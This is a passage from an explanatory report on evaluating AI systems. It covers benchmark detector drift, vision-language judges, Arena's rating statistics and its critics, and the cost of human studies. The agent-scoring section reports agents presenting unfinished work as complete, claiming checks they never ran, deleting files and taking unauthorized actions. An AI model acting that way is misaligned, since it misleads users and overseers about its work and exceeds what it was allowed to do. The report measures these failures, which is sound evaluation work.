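| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap between GenEval scores and human judgments was about three points or less for the two oldest generators and 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. New papers often claim an improvement of two or three points. The ranking also differed. Bagel scored 3.4 points higher than Gemini on GenEval, but Gemini scored 5.4 points higher than Bagel when people judged the images.

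The detector had not changed. It was trained on everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but classified an equally correct one from Bagel as a bench. As generated images came to look less like the training photographs, the detector rejected more good images.

GenEval may have misjudged individual images even when the early gaps were small, because wrongly accepted images can cancel out wrongly rejected ones in an average. Once generators make few mistakes, few images can be wrongly accepted, so most of GenEval's errors are false rejections.

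The drift also hid that the test had become too easy. When Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of each model's images to be correct. GenEval scored the four models between 79.6% and 87.2%, so they appeared to have plenty of room to improve. A developer trying to raise these scores could have gained some points by making images look more like the detector's training photographs.

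Evidence from 2026 is consistent with this account. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. This check relied on a second automatic judge and covered only GenEval's failures. Researchers still report GenEval scores. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) used GenEval's official detector, but had two different AI judges score the images on another benchmark.

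### Vision-language models as judges

Many recent metrics put questions to a vision-language model, an LLM that can also take images as input. VQAScore asks whether the image shows the whole prompt and uses the model's probability of "Yes" as the score. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath and colleagues designed Soft-TIFA, which asks a separate question about each object, number, attribute and relation. If the model gives the right answers the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the score for the image is their geometric mean:

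score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

The score is a geometric mean, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while an ordinary average would give 0.63. The geometric mean is stricter because one wrong element makes the whole picture wrong. This matters for the benchmark's harder prompts, such as seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Human judges found that the best generators got about 85% of the individual elements right but at most 35.8% of whole images.

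Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect image, Soft-TIFA scored the correct image higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. However, its average score can differ from the share of images that people judge correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Soft-TIFA averaged 44.6%, while people accepted 31.0% of the images they checked.

Vision-language models can also become less reliable judges as new image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model agreed well with people about images from generators older than itself, and less well about images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, possibly because a simple question about one object is easier to answer when the style is unfamiliar. The researchers don't rule out that it will drift over a longer period.

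*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of how well images matched their text, using seven datasets. The rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.06 and 0.30 for the CLIP score, and between 0.49 and 0.80 for the best metric on each dataset. The paper's own judge, which was trained without human ratings, was best on five of the seven. As with LLM judges of text, a correlation such as 0.49 is hard to interpret without knowing how well the human raters agreed with each other.

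Wang and colleagues had people check 150 pairwise comparisons for each of their three rankings. People and the automatic judge gave the same verdict, including ties, in 84.7% of comparisons for match, 81.3% for perceptual quality and 76.0% for appeal. Lower agreement on appeal is plausible because taste varies, but with 150 comparisons per ranking, each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points. Each comparison included the automatic judge's decision, which would inflate agreement if the human raters saw it before giving their own.

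### Variety depends on the question

Suppose one set of pictures shows eight roses in eight colours, and another shows eight kinds of flower, all red. Either could count as more varied. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, built sets like these for ten subjects, each with an attribute such as colour, material or background. Raters saw two sets side by side and said which was more diverse, or that they were equal. The table shows how often they gave the answer the researchers intended.

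| What the raters had to do | Sets of four images | Sets of eight images |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sets, with no attribute named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Compare them for a named attribute | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Count the different values of the attribute in each set, then compare | – | 77.9% |

When no attribute was named, the raters did about as well as guessing. They couldn't know that the researchers had colour in mind for the flowers, so this result doesn't show that people are bad at seeing variety. Some of the remaining errors came from the answer key. One set of chairs was meant to show eight materials, but every rater counted only three or four, because materials such as metal, iron and aluminium look alike in a picture.

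Albuquerque and colleagues used the counting version to compare five generators on 86 combinations of subject and attribute. Counting colours leaves less room for opinion than rating realism, and alpha was above 0.8 in every comparison, about twice what Otani and colleagues obtained for realism and match in their main experiment.

The researchers also tested the Vendi Score, an automatic metric that estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. Excluding ties, its choice of set matched people's about 65% of the time, and about 80% when the raters' counts differed by more than four. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better on the prepared sets, giving the intended answer more often than the human raters did. Because each result covers only the named attribute, a generator that does well on the colour of its apples may still put every apple on the same wooden table.

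## Public votes between anonymous models

The image studies recruited their raters, chose the captions and told the raters what to look for. On Arena, a public website, visitors choose to take part, write their own requests and judge the answers by their own criteria. Two unnamed models answer each request, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie before learning which models wrote them. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at UC Berkeley. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

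Arena is far larger than any recruited panel. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. On 22 November 2026, the main text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Images, video, web search and code have separate rankings. Arena sorted more than 4 million image requests into categories in February 2026, and in October it described training image generators on 5 million votes. Visitors can also give a whole task to an AI agent, and Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks in one week.

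### From votes to ratings

A plain share of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength. In the form that Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, use, the probability that a voter prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B)

where ξ_A and ξ_B are the two strengths. A program looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Arena then stretches them onto a scale like that of chess ratings, where the formula becomes

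P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the published ratings. Only the gap between them matters, so a rating of 1,500 is uninformative by itself. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, and the tenth-ranked model had 1,501.

| Gap in rating | Expected win rate of the higher model, ties counting half |
|---|---|
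| 7 (first and second) | 51.0% |
| 26 (first and tenth) | 53.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A visitor who compared the first model with the tenth would prefer the tenth almost half the time.

The site originally used chess's Elo system, which adjusts two ratings after every result and so gives recent votes more weight. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, announced in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was changing to Bradley-Terry because it gave more stable ratings and more precise intervals. But Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated after each vote, though it never settles, adapts when the incoming votes change, while a score fitted to the whole batch does not. A University of Michigan comparison of rating systems (2025) favoured a third, Glicko, especially when some models had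 far more comparisons than others.

Each rating comes with a 95% interval. In one snapshot, Arena gave the leader 1,526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and another model 1,503 ± 3 from 84,375. The first margin is easy to check. A vote between equal models is like a coin toss, so the 95% margin on a win rate after n votes is 0.98/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points, which gives

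margin ≈ 680 / √n

With 4,273 votes, this margin comes to 10.4 points. With 84,375 it comes to 2.3, slightly below the published margin of 3, probably because the opponents' ratings are uncertain too. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a model to be ranked after as few as 1,000 votes, though Arena usually waits for more. At 1,000 votes the margin would be about 21 points, nearly the gap between first and tenth place. Arena therefore shows a range of ranks beside each model. In that snapshot, the range was 1 to 3 for the leader and 3 to 10 for the model in fourth place.

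The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which votes were collected, so a bias shared by all voters, such as a preference for longer answers, would not make it wider.

### Three models in a circle

Giving each model a single strength score assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. A group of voters can break this rule even if each voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

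| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

A beats B in two votes out of three, since the first and third groups prefer it. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. If every pair meets equally often, the best-fitting strengths are all equal, so the rating model predicts a 50% win rate in each pair, when one side actually wins 67% of the time. More votes would narrow the intervals around the ratings, but the ratings would stay equal.

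Uneven pairing distorts the ranking further. If A and B meet 800 times and each other pair 100 times, the fit puts A about 98 points above B, with C halfway between, even though C beats A and loses to B. Arena reweights the votes so that the scores don't depend on how often it shows each pair, which would bring the three back to a tie. But the scores would still depend on which other models are in the ranking. If B and its votes were removed, C would lead A by 120 points although neither had changed. Fleisig and colleagues trace this dependence to a known property of the method, which in effect orders models by their average chance of beating the others in the pool.

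Tournaments between game-playing agents have the same limit. If one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, all three would get equal ratings. Those ratings would predict an even match between any two of them, although the result is certain.

It is unclear how often chatbots form such circles. One way to look for them is to compare the predicted and actual win rates for each pair. The University of Michigan team checked rankings against votes it had held back. It also tested whether each ranking system put A above C whenever A beat B and B beat C. That test is reasonable for most data, but no ranking can pass it when the models form a circle.

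### What voters reward

A vote records which answer one person liked better, for whatever reason. Some voters test the code they receive, while others skim both answers and pick the one with clearer headings. Even a slight preference shared by many voters is enough to change the ranking of the top models. If voters chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model that always wrote the longer one would gain about 35 points, more than the gap between first place and tenth.

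Arena's correction for style adds such differences to the formula. In simplified form, the log-odds that A beats B become

ξ_A − ξ_B + γ · x

where x is the difference in some feature, such as length or the amount of formatting, and γ is how strongly that feature sways voters. The program estimates γ from the votes together with the strengths, so that the preference for long answers goes into γ and not into the rating of whichever model writes them.

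The correction doesn't separate padding from substance. If a model writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, γ also includes part of its real advantage. Arena argues that rewarding style isn't wrong, because clear presentation is part of a good answer. It is more concerned that polish will hide an answer's errors.

Visitors are poorly placed to catch those errors, since people often ask about things they don't know. On 14 July 2026 Arena introduced a second ranking that takes facts into account. An automated system draws a sample of the comparisons, extracts the individual claims from both answers and keeps those that a web search could settle. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins a "factuality vote", and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. The ratings are the set that makes the following total as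 small as possible, apart from a small technical penalty:

(1 − w) · L_votes + w · L_facts

Each L measures how badly the ratings fit one kind of vote, and w is the weight on facts, 25% by default. The system had checked over 2 million claims at launch. In the text comparisons, answers averaged five claims and 87% of the claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share is likely lower.

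Most of the models that people liked best lost points as w rose. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models held steady or gained, Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell, and Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. Across all models, preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation, so the original votes carried little information about accuracy.

The factuality score has its own bias, towards answers that say little. Because it averages over claims, an answer with one safe, true claim beats a thorough one with nineteen true claims and one false. An answer with no checkable claims is never penalised, and it wins if its opponent's claims are false overall. Arena relies on the human votes to lower the ranking of models that avoid saying anything. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* also warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may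 not match what is most useful to people. At launch, visitors had to switch on the combined ranking.

### A public that chooses itself

Arena's voters are people who like trying out chatbots or want free access to them, not a sample drawn from a population. They bring the requests that interest them. These requests are real, which is an advantage over a researcher's list, but the mix differs from that of a hospital or a law firm. The mix also changes over time. Voters have grown harder to please, as the rising share of "both bad" verdicts showed, and Arena changes its procedures.

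According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026, and started counting the votes from them on 12 May. The requests in these chats were longer, harder and more often about code. The votes also showed two new biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both with extra terms in its scoring formula, as it does for style. It added the votes collected before 12 May gradually over the following month and warned that scores might shift slightly. A model could therefore have moved on the leaderboard that spring because it faced different questions.

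### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. The team examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names and published only the score of the version they chose. In the three months before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 such versions on the site and Google had 10. The team saw no such versions from academic laboratories.

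Publishing the best of several scores inflates it, because the winner is partly the luckiest. For N equally good versions the expected gain is

s · m_N

where s is the standard error of each rating and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.5 for ten draws and 2.2 for fifty. After 3,000 votes, s is roughly 6 points, so the best of fifty identical versions would look about 14 points too good. In its reply, Arena put the effect at around 11 points for the same numbers, and added that it fades as new votes arrive.

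Singh and colleagues had given much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena objected, correctly, that these figures depend on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a spread of about 65 points between them, ten times what chance produces after 3,000 votes. A spread that large would mean that the versions really differ and that Arena's voters really prefer the best one.

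The team also tested the live site by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena replied that the intervals overlap, and a 17-point difference is indeed about what to expect from two ratings with margins of roughly 21 points. But anyone who read only the ranks would have seen the same model listed five places apart. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance.

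The two sides disagree less about access to data than it first appeared. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They put the share for models with downloadable weights at 29.7%, and the share for fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the weights, at 8.9%. Arena called the 8.9% an undercount and put open models at 40.9%. But the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement was mostly about which models count as open. Access still differed between individual companies. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

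Arena's data matters because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a static benchmark of 500 requests with an LLM judge and no human voters. The researchers replied that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on this kind of request. Arena later reported evidence that training on its data can raise a model's ranking, at least for images. In October 2026, it said that training on its votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, had lifted the generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image ranking. The generator's pictures may well have improved, but the ranking can't show whether people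 outside Arena would notice, because the training and the test both relied on the same public's preferences.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to limit how many versions a developer can test privately, perhaps to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its current policy allows any developer to test several versions, subject to capacity, shares the results privately and lets the developer withdraw a version. Arena now marks a score as preliminary until a released model has collected enough fresh votes. This helps correct for lucky scores, but developers can still choose the version that suits voters best. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. The paper had found 205 models that had almost disappeared from comparisons, when the official list had 47.

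Since September 2025 the company has also sold evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, and by June 2026 its sales were running at $100 million a year. This gives outsiders a good reason to check the rankings for bias, though it doesn't show that any of them are biased.

### Deliberate manipulation

Private testing stayed within the site's rules. Fleisig and colleagues studied how far dishonest participants could move a model in the rankings, using a public file of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Each of the three kinds of manipulation they tried could raise a model by as many as 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Many effects were smaller, and one kind typically moved a model by one to seven places. Nearly every model they tested could gain places.

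The researchers altered a downloaded file, not the live site, and the paper doesn't show that anyone has done this to Arena. The live text ranking has about ninety times as many votes as that file, but the models' ratings are so close that a small change can move a model many places. The paper proposes a defence against each kind of manipulation and stresses that any open ranking that uses Bradley-Terry has this weakness, however honest its operators.

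### Ratings before the votes arrive

People want to know how good a new model is on the day it comes out, but it has no votes yet. Since 30 July 2026, Arena has used AutoEval scores to rate new models. These scores come from a reward model, a program trained on millions of past votes to score any answer by how much voters would like it.

1. The system takes real requests from the site, each with an answer that another model has already given.
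2. The new model answers the same requests.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. These probabilities go into the usual calculation as votes, alongside the human votes on other models.

The result is ready in under an hour and is labelled until enough people have voted. Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate models released afterwards. Its ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. Arena was right to test on later models, because a reward model could do well on older ones by recognising patterns in their answers.

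But a correlation that high is easier to reach when the models range from weak to excellent. Comparisons of single pairs are more informative. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15. In November, the top ten models spanned 26 points, and most neighbours were within 5 points of each other, which is too close for human votes to separate them either. An AutoEval score can therefore show that a new model is near the top, but not whether it is third or sixth. It also repeats the voters' errors, because a reward model trained on the votes of people who miss false claims isn't trained to catch them.

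### Scoring agents without a vote

Comparing two answers takes a minute, but comparing two finished software projects could take an afternoon. For agents, Arena gave up the paired vote. Each session gets a model at random, and the site records what happens. A model's score on each measure is in essence

(average result in its sessions) − (average result across all models)

Models are assigned at random, so no model gets more than its share of the easy jobs except by chance. The first version, in June 2026, averaged five measures. The first two were users' presses of an approve or disapprove button and the praise or complaints in their messages. The third was whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user corrected it. The last two were how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

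The third measure at first counted only how often a correction worked. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would score zero. On 30 September, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge, so that agents earned credit for getting things right the first time. Two weeks later it replaced the measure of recovery from failed commands, which had a similar fault, and many models changed rank. It revised the definitions again on 18 November. An agent's August and December ranks therefore measure somewhat different things.

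A user's approval is also limited evidence that an agent finished the job. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, and a user who trusts the summary will approve it. Arena's Alignment Index, added on 8 October 2026 and based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, directly measures such false claims, as well as unauthorized actions and false attributions. The failures included deleted files and checks that the agent said it had run but hadn't.

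### What an outsider can check

In December 2025, LMArena released *Arena-Rank*, the code behind its ranking. A few lines of it turn a public file of about 140,000 votes into ratings with 95% intervals. Anyone can use it to try a different formula, drop a group of votes or look for circles, where model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arena released the full history of its rankings in April 2026, and it has recorded changes to its method in a changelog since July 2025.

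Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders cannot recompute the current ranking of 427 models or check whether the published votes resemble the rest. It also does not publish the scores of withdrawn private versions. An outside team could collect new votes, but they would come from different people making different requests.

Outsiders can test parts of the process by experiment. Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 comparisons themselves to learn how often the site showed each company's models, and they entered one model twice to measure how much chance affects a rating. For the second test, they needed their own model and Arena's agreement to host it. The test also used up visitors' votes, so they stopped at two copies.

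## What testing with people costs

Arena's visitors vote without pay because they get to use the chatbots. Most researchers who test an AI system with people have to recruit and pay them, and pay is only part of what the testing requires.

### The parts of the bill

Prolific, the site used to recruit people for the customer-service and medical studies, recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists an additional fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits and 42.9% for companies. Experts cost several times as much. This table combines the fees with the starting rates in Prolific's *Introducing Domain Experts*, assuming the same fees apply to experts.

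| Participants | Pay per hour | With the academic fee | With the company fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | $12 | $16 | $17 |
| Language specialists | $30 | $40 | $43 |
| Scientists, engineers and programmers | $50 | $67 | $71 |
| Healthcare professionals and senior experts | $100 | $133 | $143 |

Pay is similar at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to grade and train AI models. Mercor says it pays an average of $86 an hour, and its postings range from $10 to $150, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026). METR paid the developers in its first trial $150 an hour, the top of that range.

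Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on the 909 conversations in their study, or $11 each. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average, and the workers earned $20 an hour.

Other costs don't appear on the recruiting site's invoice.

- **Preparation and ethics review.** Someone has to write the tasks, try them out and get approval to collect personal data. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls such studies "expensive and time-consuming". Its participants also need someone to watch them work, for safety as well as for the data.
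- **Software.** A live test needs a system for connecting people with the agent, like the one behind GuessWhich.
- **Dropouts.** Prolific doesn't charge for people who leave early. But they have now met the system, so they can't come back as newcomers.
- **Checks on the participants.** The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to do their tasks. A researcher who pays for a human partner may be getting another chatbot.

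The supply of new people can also limit a study, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues noted about GuessWhich. They recruited on Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*.

### How many games GuessWhich needed

The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of results needed from each group. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use it as their starting point:

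n = (σ_A² + σ_B²) · (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

- σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of single results in the two groups.
- Δ is the difference the researcher wants to be able to detect.
- z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold.
- z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of size Δ four times out of five.

GuessWhich reported an average of 6.86 guesses with a 95% margin of 0.53, from 280 games. The margin is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.27, and multiplying by √280 gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 guesses for a single game. To detect the observed gap of 0.33 guesses, the formula requires

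n = 2 · 4.5² · 7.85 / 0.33² ≈ 2,900

games with each version of the bot, ten times as many as people played. With 280 games, the test had only about a 14% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

A developer planning a new test should normally set Δ to the smallest difference that would change a decision, not to the gap an earlier study found. If the smallest gain that mattered were 0.9 guesses (the difference between the two bot pairs), the test would need about 390 games per version. Because the formula squares Δ, halving Δ quadruples the number of games.

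A stricter significance threshold also requires more games. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. That raises z₁ to 2.81, and GuessWhich would then need about 4,900 games per version.

The number of conversations needed to compare two agents depends on the variance of one result, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate p. If two customer-service agents each succeed about 65% of the time, detecting a five-point difference between their success rates takes about 1,430 conversations per agent. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations in total, all with one agent.

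### Several games from one person

The figure of 2,900 treats every game as independent, but each GuessWhich player played ten. Someone who asks good questions tends to do well in all of them, so the tenth game adds less information than a first game by someone new. The usual correction multiplies the required number of results by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of results per person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. When ρ is 0, the extra games are as good as new players. When ρ is 1, they are worthless.

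| ρ | Multiplier for ten games each | Games per version | Players per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 4,200 | 420 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 5,500 | 550 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 10,700 | 1,070 |

With ρ at 0.1, the two versions together would need about 1,100 players for half an hour each. At today's recommended rate and the academic fee, that would cost roughly $8,800. If each person played one game, the test would need only 5,800 games and cost about $4,600, but it would use up 5,800 newcomers, each of whom would have to read the instructions for one three-minute game.

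Everyone could instead play five games with each version. Differences between players would then cancel out, and about 520 people would be enough. But players carry habits from one version to the other, which is a serious problem in a test of how well newcomers do. Randomising the order balances this effect between the versions but doesn't remove it.

### Agents, versions and user groups

The cost grows with every agent and every group of users. If each version of a customer-service agent needs 1,430 conversations per user group to detect a five-point difference, testing five versions with three groups takes 21,450 conversations. That would cost about $236,000 at the price Dou and colleagues paid per conversation. Testing whether the gap between two agents differs from one group to another takes four times as many conversations in total as detecting a difference of the same size between the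 two agents in a single group.

Researchers can't easily do without groups of human participants. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results come from one mostly English-speaking American population, and that coding, web and clinical tasks would each need a separate comparison with people.

Studies with people also take long enough that a provider may update the model halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such updates among the threats to a valid result. Even if the version stays fixed, a newer one may be out before the analysis is finished.

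A development team may build hundreds of versions and discard nearly all of them, and a human test costs as much for a discarded version as for one that ships. Developers therefore tend to use automatic metrics and simulators for everyday choices and test only a few late candidates with people. Dou and colleagues note that cost often limits human evaluations to a few models. Relying on the cheaper tests may lead developers to discard the version people would have preferred, as could have happened with the Off-Belief agents in Hanabi.

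### DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested agents in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D home. One player, the setter, gave instructions such as "take the ball from the shelf", and the other, the solver, carried them out. In live tests, a person played the setter and judged the agent, which played the solver. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), testing each agent this way took about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or about 183 hours of human time.

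The Standardised Test Suite replaces the live partner with recordings.

1. Researchers choose moments from games between two people. The first suite had 160 of them, ten in each of 16 categories.
2. The program replays the recording up to a takeover point, such as the moment after the instruction, and makes the agent repeat what the human solver did.
3. The agent then acts on its own for a fixed time. It does this ten times per scenario, which gives 1,600 continuations.
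4. People watch the videos, skipping through them as they like, and mark each one as a success or a failure.

People still judge every result, but nobody has to play. This cut the human time per agent to about 30 hours, less than a sixth of what it was, and let the team test 5.5 times as many agents a month. The team went on to test over 500 agents, which would have taken about 92,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work, with live tests.

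The suite's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the live tests, compared with 0.64 for a set of automatically scored scripted tasks and 0.46 for the probability that the agent assigned to recorded human actions. The reported p-values imply that the 0.64 and 0.46 come from only about 19 agents. If the 0.81 does too, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.9, so the suite may not predict the live tests better than the scripted tasks do. Some of the agents were also deliberately weakened, such as one without vision, which made them easy to rank.

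The live test was an imperfect standard. People gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which inflated those agents' scores. The suite gives every agent the same instructions, but the human judges introduced errors. When people attempted the scenarios, they passed only about 73%, and in a review of 100 of the failures, 41 came from mistaken or overly strict marking or from ambiguous cases.

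The method's main limitation is that the setter does nothing after the takeover point. The agent can't ask the setter what they meant or hand them an object, so the suite leaves out much of what makes a task interactive. The suite also starts each agent from a situation that a competent person created, which a weak agent might never have reached. The software has to restore the world exactly as it was in the recording, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

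DeepMind suggested letting a trained agent play the setter after the takeover. *SWE-Together* (2026) does something similar for programming by rebuilding recorded coding sessions with a simulated user in place of the original person. It separately measures whether the simulated user still asks for what that person wanted. It also counts how often the simulated user corrects the agent, since a better agent should need less correction.

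A simulated user built from old conversations can become unreliable when a new agent behaves differently from the old one. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, proved that training a simulator on conversations labelled afterwards biases it, and that the variance of the resulting scores can grow geometrically when the new agent differs from the old one. A simulator that learns from the label "frustrated customer" may act frustrated before the agent has made any mistake, because the label describes how the recorded conversation turned out.

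### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Dou and colleagues estimated that their simulated users cost less than 3% as much as the human study. When they grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, the simulated ratings had rank correlations with people's ratings of 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for writing. However, the simulators used profiles that the team had extracted from the human conversations, so someone had to pay for those conversations first.

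A researcher who can afford a few human results and many simulated ones can combine them, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first sum covers N tasks that only simulated users did, where f_j is the simulated result on task j. The second sum covers n other tasks that both people and simulated users did, where Y_i is the human result on task i and f_i is the simulated one. The second term measures the simulation's error and corrects for it.

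For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. On another 100 tasks, it succeeds 77% of the time with simulated users and 62% with people. The correction is −15 points, so the estimated success rate with people is 60%. This is lower than the 62% measured with people because the simulated results suggest that those 100 tasks were slightly easier than average.

An improved version multiplies the simulated part by a weight λ:

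θ̂_λ = Ȳ + λ · (f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here Ȳ is the average human result, and f̄_N and f̄_n are the average simulated results on the large and the small set of tasks. A λ of 1 gives the first formula, and a λ of 0 ignores the simulation. If simulation is nearly free, N can be so large that f̄_N has almost no random error. The variance is then

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

where r is the correlation between human and simulated results on the same task, and σ_Y and σ_f are their standard deviations. This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_f, and substituting that value gives

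(1 − r²) · σ_Y² / n

Testing with people alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/n, so adding the simulation reduces the variance by a fraction r². The table shows the effect for several correlations, assuming that human and simulated results have the same variance.

| Correlation r | Variance with λ = 1 | Variance with the best λ | People needed instead of 1,000, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% | 910 |
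| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 190 |

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of participants needed by only a quarter, or not at all if λ is fixed at 1. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it by four fifths. The table also explains an apparent disagreement between two papers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says that poor predictions fail to help, while *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that they can make an estimate worse. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate in either version, but they can make it noisier unless λ is chosen well.

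Chen and colleagues found that adding simulated results helps little beyond about 10 to 20 for each human result.

### How large the saving is in practice

In the formula, r is the correlation between single results, such as one person's success on one task and the simulated result on that task. Dou and colleagues report correlations between averages over many conversations, which are less noisy, so their figures can't be used in the formula.

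For pass-or-fail tasks, chance limits r even if the simulator is perfect. In Sierra's repeated runs of τ-bench's retail tasks, differences between tasks accounted for about 53% of the variance in single results, and the rest was chance. If results with people varied in the same way, a perfect simulator run once per task would have an r of 0.53 and reduce the number of participants needed by 28%. Averaging many runs per task would raise that reduction to at most 53%. Zhou and colleagues had people do every task equally often, which already removes the luck of which tasks people get and leaves nothing for the simulation to correct.

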